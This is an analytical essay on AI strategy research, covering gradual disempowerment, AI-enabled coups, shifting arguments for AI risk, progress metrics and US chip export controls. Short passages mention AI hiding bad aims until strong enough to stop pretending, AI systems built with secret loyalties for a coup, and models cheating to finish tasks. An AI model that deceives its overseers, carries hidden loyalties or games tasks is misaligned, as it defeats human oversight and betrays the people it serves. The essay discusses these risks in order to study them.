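Successful predictions, the most familiar sign of progress, are misleading when the rival view predicts the same thing. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand more decisions to AI. People who think AI will make everyone better off expect that too, so growing use of AI in business is little evidence of who is right. A more useful prediction would be that as governments need fewer workers, they will become less responsive to voters, because the optimists would expect voting to keep protecting people.

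### The 2019 challenge to strategy research

In 2019, three researchers and one of their critics made opposite predictions about whether more strategic analysis would find anything important. In *A case for strategy research*, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued that the field of existential risk needed more strategy research, and that a new organisation, Convergence Analysis, had a role to play. They expected the value of research in a field to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, because the questions are vague and hard to separate. Then each answer suggests new questions, and the work speeds up. Eventually researchers have either solved the big questions or found them intractable, and more practical work becomes a better use of their time.

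They thought existential risk was still near the beginning of the curve. As evidence that strategy research could be valuable, they cited past crucial considerations, such as the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each cause an existential catastrophe.

Max Daniel, another researcher, commented that the field was much closer to the end. He believed that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that people had already found nearly all the ones they could reliably find with this type of research. Given how much the Future of Humanity Institute and others had invested, he would have expected to be able to name more useful results from the previous five years if more of this research were valuable. He was especially pessimistic about outside researchers trying to work out from their desks how to divide resources among existential risks.

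Daniel was more hopeful about strategy work tied to a practical decision, and about narrower factual projects, such as collecting better data on AI spending or interviewing American officials about their understanding of AI. He thought reducing strategic uncertainty would usually look more like executives debating in a meeting than like Newton discovering the laws of motion. One of the authors replied that companies can adjust their strategy by watching their profits, but that groups working on existential risk have no such signal.

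Daniel pointed out that he and the authors were making different predictions, and that they could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted this in good humour and added that foundational research might take time.

Convergence Analysis didn't meet the challenge quickly. *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, January 2020) was still about what strategy research consists of. The paper may help people do that research, but it doesn't offer a new crucial consideration. The organisation's later work on scenario planning was also largely about method.

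Two 2025 papers by other people are better candidates. Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), from the same year as the dispute, helps to show how new their ideas were, because it lists the main arguments then in circulation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, had already argued that AI could make human values fade from prominence without any sudden jump in its abilities. Another argument was that AI would intensify competition until it eroded what people value.

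So the broad idea of gradual disempowerment was at least six years old, though *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, treats them as recent. Christiano and Grace expected the harm if nobody solved alignment before AI spread through the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because a company with perfectly obedient AI would still face pressure to replace its workers. They also describe how the damage would spread. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and public opinion, which then let them replace more people. The 2025 paper recommends measuring how much influence people still have over institutions. The 2019 arguments gave little reason to do this, even to a reader worried about competition. The paper therefore adds something substantial to an old idea.

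The other paper, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about AI-enabled coups. Its subject was also familiar, since the arguments known in 2019 included the danger that AI could make totalitarian regimes more robust. Its main contribution was to explain how a small group could take power in an established democracy. Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. A leader with enough loyal AI systems wouldn't need their cooperation. The systems could even have secret loyalties, built in by someone at the company that trained them. This explanation leads to specific advice that a general warning about dictators doesn't, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and not letting one official control all the most capable ones.

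If "nearly exhausted" means that further desk research wouldn't change the advice, these papers are evidence against Daniel's view. Kulveit and colleagues in particular did the kind of conceptual work he doubted. But he gave the authors a few years, and the papers came after nearly six. The coup paper also examines who within a company or government could give orders to AI, which is close to the practical work he was hopeful about. And neither paper is as important as the first realisation that AI might be an existential risk. Daniel was probably right that large discoveries had become rare and slow, but wrong if he thought the remaining ones would hardly matter. Both sides could claim to have won because neither had said what would count as "valuable".

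### Whether the case for AI risk was refined or abandoned

Adamczewski's summary raises the more uncomfortable possibility that people kept their conclusion and replaced the reasons for it. As he describes it, the early argument assumed that AI would suddenly jump far ahead of everything else. This supported three further claims. The leading system could overpower everyone because it would have no close rivals. People couldn't learn by trial and error because they couldn't recover from the first serious failure. And a system with bad aims could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. With slower progress, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people earlier and get caught.

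Later arguments did not assume the jump, and some did not assume misalignment either. They pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski found that these arguments were generally less detailed, and that the harms unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for cases where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He compared this to a check engine light, since it may indicate motivated reasoning and the community should look more closely. He thought the warning mattered because outside critics rarely engaged and nobody can yet see how efforts to shape the distant future turn out.

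The change could have innocent explanations. Newcomers may join because of the old arguments, then disagree with them and develop better ones. The group may also widen. A comment on Adamczewski's summary suggests that some people already thought in 2010 that misuse was the main danger, but weren't yet part of the community. Another says that many people motivated by the possibility of a sudden jump had always thought it less than 50 percent likely, but still worth preparing for.

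One way to tell a refinement from a retreat is to check whether the probabilities still add up. Suppose someone gave a sudden jump a 50 percent chance, thought a jump would lead to catastrophe 60 percent of the time, and saw no danger without one. Their total risk was 30 percent. If they now give the jump only a 10 percent chance, it contributes 6 percent. If they still put the total at 30 percent, the other 24 points must come from futures without a jump, so their chance of catastrophe in those futures must have risen from zero to about 27 percent. They may have good reasons for that change, but they should be able to state them. If they can't, their conclusion was probably never based on the argument.

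The recommendations should change too. If AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before large ones, and it becomes less urgent to solve every problem in advance. One reply in the same discussion is that a visible failure may still be hard to fix, and a slightly misaligned system may be too useful to switch off. This is a refinement because it explains how the danger could remain without the old premise, but it needs its own evidence about how companies respond to failures.

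Part of the old case has weakened. It often included a story in which someone gives a very capable machine a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and the machine pursues it with disastrous results for everyone. Garfinkel objected in 2018 that developers generally shape a system's behaviour as it becomes more capable, rather than giving it a goal afterwards. He added that machine learning works well for things people can't state precisely, such as what makes a face recognisable. Hutchinson observes that today's models can infer what people want from a short, vague request. When they go wrong, they often do so in ways people can understand, such as cheating to finish a task.

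Her account suggests that the field has partly responded as it should. People say they shifted their concern from misaligned AI to concentrated human power partly because alignment looks more promising than it did. The argument about gradual loss of control mostly refines the original one. The field retreated when it stopped expecting a sudden jump and when it dropped the paperclip story. The argument about coups doesn't depend on misaligned AI, so it can't repair the older argument, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

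### Chalmers's test of progress in philosophy

David Chalmers describes this pattern in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, where he says that philosophical arguments typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement". When an objection succeeds against one version of a view, its supporters usually give up a premise they don't need and defend a better version. Mathematicians start from axioms that hardly anyone rejects, and scientists start from observations, so their arguments can force agreement. Philosophers seldom have premises that strong.

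Chalmers judges a field's progress by whether it converges on true answers to its big questions. He counts a question as big if people in the field considered it big at the time, and measures how much agreement on the answers increases over a period. One suitable measure of agreement is 1 − *D*/*E*, where *D* is how much people disagree and *E* is how much they would disagree by chance. If 20 percent of pairs of people disagree and chance would produce 50 percent, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, while full agreement scores 1. Because people could converge on a mistake, Chalmers must also assume that convergence in the sciences is at least as likely to be towards the truth as convergence in philosophy.

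Philosophy does poorly on this test compared with the hard sciences. In a 2009 survey, philosophers at 99 leading departments answered 30 questions, and no answer reached 60 percent support on 23 of them. Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He counts about ten of Hilbert's problems as clearly solved and seven as partly solved, while none of Russell's questions has led to universal agreement.

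Philosophers have agreed that certain theories are wrong and that some claims follow from others, so Chalmers doesn't conclude that they have learned nothing. Daily Nous' *In Which Areas of Philosophy Should We Expect Faster Progress?* (2023) compares this to building a house, where a lot of necessary work comes before the first wall. Strategic analysis has made some progress of this sort. For example, it is now clearer which arguments depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Knowing this is useful, but it isn't enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for a slowdown.

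Muehlhauser's impression was that AI strategy was failing Chalmers's test in 2021. But AI strategy differs from philosophy in an important way, because events can answer some of its questions. Although no event will settle whether we have free will, people will one day know how fast AI went from human level to something far beyond it.

### Five questions from 2012

Muehlhauser's 2012 list of questions makes it possible to do for AI strategy roughly what Chalmers did with Hilbert and Russell. These are rough grades for five of them as of late 2026:

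| Question in 2012 | State in late 2026 | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| What methods can we use to predict technological development? | Partly answered | Analysis and events |
| How hard will a takeoff be? | Reformulated, still open | Analysis and events |
| What can we do to reduce the risk of an AI arms race? | Reformulated, still open | Events |
| How feasible is oracle AI? | Answered for today's systems | Events |
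| What is the value of strategy compared with direct work? | Open | Little change |

Forecasters have better methods than they did in 2012 because they can now extend measured trends, such as how performance improves with computing power or how long a task AI can complete. Researchers had to invent the measurements, but they could do so only because companies had built systems worth measuring. These methods work better for predicting the next step in a trend than for predicting the date of transformative AI, as Kokotajlo's quick change of forecast in early 2026 suggests.

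Analysts now ask separately how long takeoff would last and whether it would include a sudden jump, two questions that the term "hard takeoff" combined. Models such as the AI Futures Project's replace that single label with dates for a series of milestones. Hutchinson describes progress so far as continuous and medium-fast, which counts against the old picture of AI going from nearly useless to superintelligent in days. But the 2012 question was about what happens after AI reaches human level, and progress before that point is only indirect evidence. Progress could remain continuous and still become very fast once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

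In 2012 analysts treated an AI arms race as something to prevent. By 2026 companies and governments were openly competing, and analysts had mostly turned to making the competition less dangerous, for example with a slowdown that each side can verify. Export controls on chips, to which Saif Khan's papers contributed, gave the United States another tool, though people disagree about whether such controls calm a race or intensify it. More people now recognize the danger, but that hasn't solved the problem. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked national security professionals about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Sixty-one percent put the probability at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

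An oracle AI only answers questions and doesn't act in the world. Chatbots settled whether a very capable system can work this way, at least at today's level of capability. Companies then connected the same models to browsers, files and programming tools, because customers wanted finished work as well as answers. The more important question turned out to be whether anyone would keep a useful system confined to answering, and few did, because of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Whether an oracle far more intelligent than its users would be safe is still open, since it could mislead them through its answers.

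In 2019, Daniel and *A case for strategy research* disagreed about the value of strategy compared with direct work, such as alignment research, and nobody has measured it since. Rozendal and colleagues made the question more precise by suggesting that the answer depends on how mature the field is, but people still disagree about how mature it is. The other four grades give some support to Daniel's preference for work grounded in facts, because analysis made the most progress on those questions where it had something to measure. But they don't show that strategists could have just waited for events. OpenAI's researchers measured how language models improve with more computing power, but other people, at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, had to ask what growing computing power implied about when transformative AI would arrive.

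## Research that became policy: export controls on AI chips

Governments can restrict the computing power that strategists measure, because companies train and run advanced AI on specialised chips that only a few factories in the world can make. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful of these chips and of the machines for making them. Several officials behind these export controls had earlier published research that recommended some of them. Strategic analysis of AI seldom makes it into law, so this case is a rare chance to ask separately whether an argument was thorough, influential and correct.

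### Khan's papers

Saif Khan, an intellectual property lawyer with two degrees in physics, studied chips at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In December 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* already made the central claim that China could not make leading chips without photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones. Four months later, CSET's *AI Chips* called these results preliminary and announced further reports on the supply chain, on China's chances of replacing it and on what governments should do.

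Muehlhauser followed the series as it came out. After one paper, or even five, he couldn't tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the key premises and potential defeaters (objections that, if true, would remove the support for the conclusion). He thought the resulting case for a particular set of policies was robust, though still uncertain. He saw two January 2021 reports as the culmination of the series. They came out only 13 months after the first paper, so his two years presumably include research done before it.

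The most basic premise was that China had chokepoints, items it needed for advanced chips and that only the United States and its allies produced. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) split chipmaking into its parts and estimated who supplied each one. American companies contributed 39 percent of the total value, companies from allied countries and Taiwan 53 percent, and Chinese companies 6 percent. The chokepoints mattered more than these totals. American companies, for instance, had 96 percent of the market for chip design software.

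The next premise was that China couldn't replace these items soon. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) reviewed Chinese toolmakers' progress. One planned to introduce an "immersion" lithography machine, a type that Dutch and Japanese companies already sold, but he expected it to process silicon less than a third as fast as the leading machines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial version and might never succeed.

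Governments would also have to decide how advanced a factory must be before the restrictions apply. The industry labels each generation of chips with a number of nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Khan compared four cut-offs:

| Block machines for chips at or below | Cost of using the older chips still open to China, compared with 5 nm chips | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
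| 45 nm | 25 times | Moderate at first, because China already had many such factories |
| 28 nm | 13 times | Strong in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | Strong in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | Long-lasting, but perhaps too small to matter |

He preferred 28 or 16 nanometres, where the restrictions would hurt and China would still struggle to get round them.

Khan then considered what could go wrong. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other machines, such as those that etch and inspect chips, though the rules would be more complicated and China would probably catch up sooner. If China put all its subsidies into lithography, governments could restrict every kind of chokepoint machine at once, forcing it to replace them all in parallel. Toolmakers would lose Chinese customers, but world demand for chips would stay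 the same, so chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere and buy the same machines. Until then, governments could compensate the toolmakers with research funding. If China stopped exporting rare earths, other countries could mine more. After it briefly cut exports in 2010, its share of world production fell from 97 to 71 percent over the following years.

The recommendation was for the United States and its allies to jointly deny China the machines and materials for making advanced chips, but to keep selling it finished chips for peaceful commercial use. They would block chip sales only to the Chinese military and other state bodies, or for dangerous uses. China would then stay dependent on imported chips, and suppliers could cut off any buyer who misused them. Khan opposed a broad ban on chip sales because it could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry.

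Khan thoroughly examines whether the controls would hold China back, but gives much less scrutiny to whether this would make the world safer. He offers reasons to think it would, such as preventing arms races and surveillance, without testing them the way he tests the claims about lithography.

### How much the research influenced the law

The best evidence that the research influenced policy is that the researchers went into government. Khan testified to a Senate committee in March 2021 and later worked on chip policy at the National Security Council. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and others from CSET had joined the Biden administration by 2021. They had instructions from as early as the presidential transition to work on controls for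 chipmaking machines, and they quickly began turning their ideas into a plan. Chivvis (2026), in a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China strategy, dates the internal strategy paper to the summer of 2021 and the first plan for the controls to the end of that year.

It is therefore well established that people who had written the research helped to write the rules, but only an inference that their papers changed anybody's mind. Biden's advisers may have hired these researchers because they already agreed with them. The American government had also begun to restrict chip technology before Khan's main reports appeared. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. In 2020 the same administration used an obscure rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei with American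 equipment. A commission set up by Congress recommended controls on China in 2021, and its research director, Chris McGuire, also joined the Biden administration. China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 influenced the timing of the rules, and one official told Chivvis that the exercises "enabled us to pull the trigger".

The United States would probably have imposed some export controls without Khan's papers. The papers more likely affected which machines officials restricted and how soon they had a workable plan.

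The law also departed from the 2021 recommendation in two ways. The United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join, which they did in January 2023. And it barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies in general, while Khan had wanted to keep civilian sales open. On civilian sales, his brief was closer to the side that lost the debate inside the administration. Chivvis reports that Treasury officials wanted to keep China dependent on American technology, because they expected it to catch up regardless and thought a ban would speed up its own chipmaking. The National Security Council wanted stricter controls, partly because a company can combine many older chips to match the computing power of newer ones.

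Khan later defended the stricter policy, which he had helped to design. When President Trump suggested in August 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its next chip, Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". He may have had good reasons to change his position, since computing power had become much more important to AI by then. But because the chip ban was stricter than what he recommended in 2021, its results don't directly test that recommendation.

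### What happened to the premises

The premise about EUV has held up so far. According to *The Lithography Loophole*, a June 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, the controls have kept EUV machines out of China. Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry does, and Chinese AI companies lack the computing power to serve their models to users worldwide. This is the defenders' strongest evidence, although less than six of Khan's ten years have passed.

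The same report also contains some of the best evidence that the controls are failing. AEI estimates that in 2026 China's several hundred older lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that Huawei packages into AI chips. Chinese companies got much of their equipment legally. A congressional report, described in California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China’s Chipmaking Industry*, found that they bought more than $38 billion of chipmaking machines in 2024. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, told Congress that there were "large gaps" in the controls on chipmaking machines, which he considered separately from the chips themselves (Ball, 2025).

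Khan had foreseen that China could still reach the 7-nanometre generation without EUV, and he asked the Netherlands and Japan to ban immersion machines for that reason. They tightened their rules later, and by less than the United States wanted. China's output is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in how governments carried out the advice than of one in Khan's analysis of the machines. But the advice was weaker than it looked because it would work only if three governments cooperated, and Khan knew that the Dutch might refuse.

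Critics also argue that the ban gave Huawei a protected home market. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), a partisan newsletter article, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, which fits the Treasury's prediction. But demand for AI chips has grown in most places, and China was spending about $15 billion a year on chip subsidies before the ban, so Huawei would probably have grown anyway, though nobody knows by how much.

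Smuggling has weakened the ban, though its scale is uncertain. Khan thought companies were unlikely to divert chipmaking machines to forbidden factories, because each machine fills a room and breaks easily. Chips are far easier to move. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes three men charged in Singapore with obtaining servers under false pretences. The servers had then gone to Malaysia. It also cites vendors in Shenzhen who reported sales involving hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, which is hard to reconcile with these reports. But the known cases came to light by chance, so they are a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling.

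Chinese companies could also rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. In 2021 Khan had called cloud computing a "backdoor" and suggested that providers check the identity of large customers, since a Chinese buyer could hide behind an American shell company. The government left the gap largely open for years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced chips, and that data centres there supplied computing power to China.

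A new American rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips used to train models for Chinese companies, and existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule may not survive unchanged, because the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules and, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), had asked Congress for a law giving it this authority.

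These loopholes make it hard to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models. Amodei estimates that those models are still close behind American ones, and critics can reasonably ask what four years of controls have achieved. Defenders can answer that a Chinese company may have trained its model on chips it bought before the ban, rented abroad or smuggled, but they could explain away every Chinese success this way. The November rule offers a fairer test. If the government enforces it and rented chips were important, the companies that relied on them should fall further behind over the next year or two. If they don't, the defenders' explanation will be much less convincing.

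Khan worried too much about the American industry. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 despite the ban, yet China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, so its total revenue grew more than fourfold. Demand from other countries far exceeded the lost Chinese orders. This mistake made his recommendation milder than it might otherwise have been.

Khan probably underestimated the risk of retaliation. He rated the risk from gallium, a metal used in some chips, as only moderate, and noted that China had so far done little in response to American restrictions. China has since restricted exports of a growing list of minerals. In May 2025 the United States responded to China's halt in rare earth exports by restricting chip design software, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some sales. However, Khan had warned that broad restrictions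 on finished chips, which the United States went on to adopt, would make retaliation more likely.

Some critics think controls of this kind tend to fail whatever the details. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the system Western countries used to keep technology from the Soviet Union during the Cold War. CoCom's list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect, and the Soviet Union got key technologies anyway. The American controls have grown similarly, with major additions in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The comparison is weaker on access to technology, since AEI reports that China still has no EUV machines.

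### Slowing China and lowering AI risk

Judging whether the controls worked requires knowing how advanced Chinese AI would be without them. If Chinese models are nine months behind American ones, the controls could account for all of that gap or none of it, since American companies might have been nine months ahead anyway because of better researchers or more money. The harms may also come later than the benefits. Chinese companies are short of chips now, but if the controls lead China to build a complete chip industry of its own, the United States will lose the leverage that Khan wanted to preserve.

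People with a stake in the answer have supplied much of the evidence. Khan, McGuire and Chhabra helped make the policy they now defend, and Nvidia sells the chips. A more independent study could compare Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad with those that had to use Huawei's, if it accounted for differences in money and talent.

The goal of the controls has also changed since 2021. Khan wanted to stop dangerous uses of chips and advised against using controls for purely economic ends. Biden's officials at first wanted to stay a couple of generations ahead, then decided in 2022 that America needed the largest lead possible. Under Trump the controls became a bargaining tool. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H20 chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In November, after trade talks with China, it suspended another rule for a year, and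 by early 2026 it had begun to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case, as JD Supra reported. These concessions are failures if the goal is to hold back Chinese AI, but a trade negotiator might count them as successes. Even Khan had suggested offering China looser controls if it ended its chip subsidies.

None of these goals is to lower the risk from advanced AI. Khan came closest in a short passage of his 2021 brief, which proposed tracking AI chips so that governments could cut off anyone who developed AI unsafely and might start a race in which everyone neglects safety. The controls that followed depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer loses access even if it is more careful than an American one that keeps it.

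Export controls could still make AI safer by giving American companies more time for the slowdown that Lifland and his colleagues want. But the companies might use that time to get further ahead, which is closer to what Biden's officials asked for. The controls might also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Treasury officials thought China would have more reason to bargain over AI if it still depended on American technology. In November 2024, two years after the controls began, Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. So some agreement was possible despite the controls, but this one didn't require either country to give up progress in AI, as a slowdown would.

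## The time and labour the analysis needs

Khan's series ran for about two years before Muehlhauser could see that it was making strategic progress. Muehlhauser considers that a normal amount of time. He has learned most from unusually thorough studies, which often take one to five person-years (years of full-time work by one person).

The resulting reports are also long. Those he lists on when transformative AI will arrive total about 355,000 words, excluding the accompanying spreadsheets and conversation notes. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is about 27,000 words. Muehlhauser's own report on consciousness is about 145,000 words, and it helped Open Philanthropy decide to extend its animal welfare grants to fish. So a very long report can change what a funder does, although Muehlhauser worked for this funder.

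A small field can't answer many questions when each study takes this much work. If the roughly 60 people Clarke counted in early 2022 had all worked on nothing else, they could have finished between 12 and 60 such studies a year.

### Long reports and short papers

Muehlhauser thinks one-off papers and blog posts under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when they are done well. They may help with narrower tactical questions, but they are too thin to persuade people or support later work.

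A commenter found this hard to believe. In most fields, researchers publish narrow papers and others combine them into a bigger picture. Khan himself first published shorter papers, which people could criticise, and wrote the long reports once he knew which lines of research were worth pursuing. Someone who starts with one huge report gets less of that criticism and may learn too late that a premise was wrong.

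Muehlhauser agreed that small pieces can add up, and that Khan's did. But he thought they almost never do when different authors build on each other's papers. A single author or team remembers why it rejected an assumption three papers ago, but a newcomer knows only what is in the papers.

The two disagreed less about length than about who builds the analysis. Even Carlsmith's report is under 100 pages. Different authors do sometimes improve on each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues added a good deal to an idea that Christiano and Grace had put forward, though it took about six years. The best arrangement may be Khan's, in which one researcher publishes in instalments. Muehlhauser also advises investigators to share rough drafts early, which brings in some of the criticism the commenter wanted, but only from people the author thinks to ask.

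### Who can do the work and who pays for it

In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people put the very long-term future first, and few of them had the skills for AI governance. Most of his grants in the area went to people who didn't share that outlook. He wanted to give them strategic questions too, but found it hard to define the projects, usually because how people tackle a question depends on why they are asking it. For example, an economist asked to study AI and wages might look only at the next ten years, while a strategist would want to know whether workers could lose their bargaining power for good.

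Training insiders is also slow. Muehlhauser recommends that newcomers first study many subjects, talk at length with experienced people, and ideally work both in a government and at a leading AI company. Anyone who follows this advice will spend years preparing for a first report. He suggests that newcomers can start sooner by taking on a narrow question that someone with that experience has already picked out.

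The field has grown since then. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 49 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, with the equivalent of 500 full-time staff and growth of about 30 percent a year. But the list includes campaign groups and government offices, and only about a third of the staff work at organisations that McAleese classes as research groups. Even that share is too high, since a researcher at one of these groups, listed with 25 people, guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI. On the other hand, the list omits people at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety. The number of people doing strategic analysis is probably closer to 100 than to 500.

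Funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen other funders. Manifund expects the two largest of these, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, to give $250 million and $200 million this year.

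Only a small part of this funding pays for strategy, and neither source gives the amount. Coefficient is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient also has a team, launched in 2025, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that he couldn't find enough good uses for his budget. Coefficient Giving now reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own growth depends mainly on staff time. Since experienced strategists take years to train, doubling the budget won't soon double the number of good studies.

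### When a study is worth the wait

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something before deciding. It depends on the date of the decision as much as on the quality of the research.

Suppose a foundation must choose between a campaign for an AI slowdown and a campaign for stricter safety standards. The better campaign scores 100 and the other scores 0. The foundation gives the slowdown a 60 percent chance of being better, so if it chooses now its expected score is 60. A two-year study would pick the better campaign 80 percent of the time and cost 2 points. A one-year study would be right 70 percent of the time and cost 1 point. These are the expected scores after subtracting the cost:

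| Plan | Decision due in three years | Decision due in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 60 | 60 |
| One-year study | 69 | 69 |
| Two-year study | 78 | 58 |

The longer study is worth 18 points if the foundation has three years before it must choose. If it has only one year, the study will be finished too late to inform the choice, and the 2 points are wasted. The foundation could ask for a year's postponement, but that is better than doing the shorter study only if waiting does less than 9 points of harm.

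This counts in favour of short papers, since a rough answer before the deadline can be more useful than a thorough one after it. But a study can be too rough. If it were right only 55 percent of the time, the foundation should back the slowdown whatever the study found, because the foundation's first guess is more reliable. The study would then be useless, which is close to Muehlhauser's complaint.

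Strategists rarely know their deadline. If the foundation might have either one year or three, the longer study is the better choice only when the chance of having three years is above 55 percent. Researchers can avoid some of this risk by publishing what they have after the first year and then continuing the study.

Over longer periods, the type of work also matters. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason to delay work and several to start early. The reason to delay is that people foresee the distant future poorly, so someone who spends a decade on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought this could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth as much now as later.

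Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a movement's direction sooner saves more effort. A researcher who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and an hour spent recruiting people may yield many hours of their work. Ord thought early work of these kinds could be worth ten times as much as later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, so adding more people doesn't help much. Ord was least sure about this effect, but it fits Khan's series, in which the later papers relied on the earlier ones.

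Strategic analysis mostly sets direction, so by this argument it should come early. One commenter replied that people also learn by trying concrete research and seeing what works, and that a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk about it. Ord had already allowed for some such research early on. The tenfold figures are his guesses, and nobody in the discussion tested them.

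His advice also depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. Coefficient is now planning for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. On that timeline, recruiting and training are less useful, and specific research is less likely to aim at the wrong problem. Setting direction keeps more of its value because there are far more resources to direct. A study that improved the use of 1 percent of Coefficient's $1 billion would affect $10 million in a year.

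### Putting a price on research

Unlike the foundation in the example, real funders have to guess how much a good decision is worth. In 2022 Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute tried to find out how good informed people are at such guesses. He asked six researchers he respected to spend an hour or two comparing 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a wiki stub to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Each researcher used an app that displayed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere hoped to combine the estimates into a standard unit of research value.

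The six ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much their values differed. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about four trillion. In a comment on the results, one commenter defended ratios of this size by arguing that *Superintelligence* had perhaps 100,000 times as many readers as the wiki stub, concerned a question at least 1,000 times as important, and contained 1,000 times as many new ideas, which multiply to 100 billion.

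Individual researchers also gave inconsistent answers. Misha Yagudin's answers along a chain of comparisons implied that one work was worth 400 times as much as another, but Yagudin's direct comparison of the two gave 33 times. Leech took particular care to be consistent, but the ratio for one of his pairs was still 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

The exercise itself caused some of this. A few participants weren't sure what "value" meant, and more time would probably have helped. A deeper problem, raised in another comment, is that most of the value of research may come from rare events, such as one funder making a different decision because of one report. Without tracing those events, a rater has little basis for a rating. A funder could use ratings like these to choose between two proposals, but not to decide whether a study is worth $1 million. Sempere became more sceptical of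 both the individual ratings and the average. He suggested that raters make their own answers more consistent and then explain them to one another before anyone combines the results.

### Whether AI makes the work cheaper

An AI system might finish the foundation's two-year study in a week, in time for either deadline. That would be a great improvement if the study were as good as it looked. But if the foundation believes the study is right 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 55, it will follow the study's advice and score 55 on average, which is worse than doing no research. So the value of the time saved depends on whether people can tell good strategic work from bad.

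In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. For some tasks, they can check whether a number, such as a test score, goes up. In ordinary science, they can run an experiment or verify a proof. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue. He puts the design of overall strategies for safe AI in this group.

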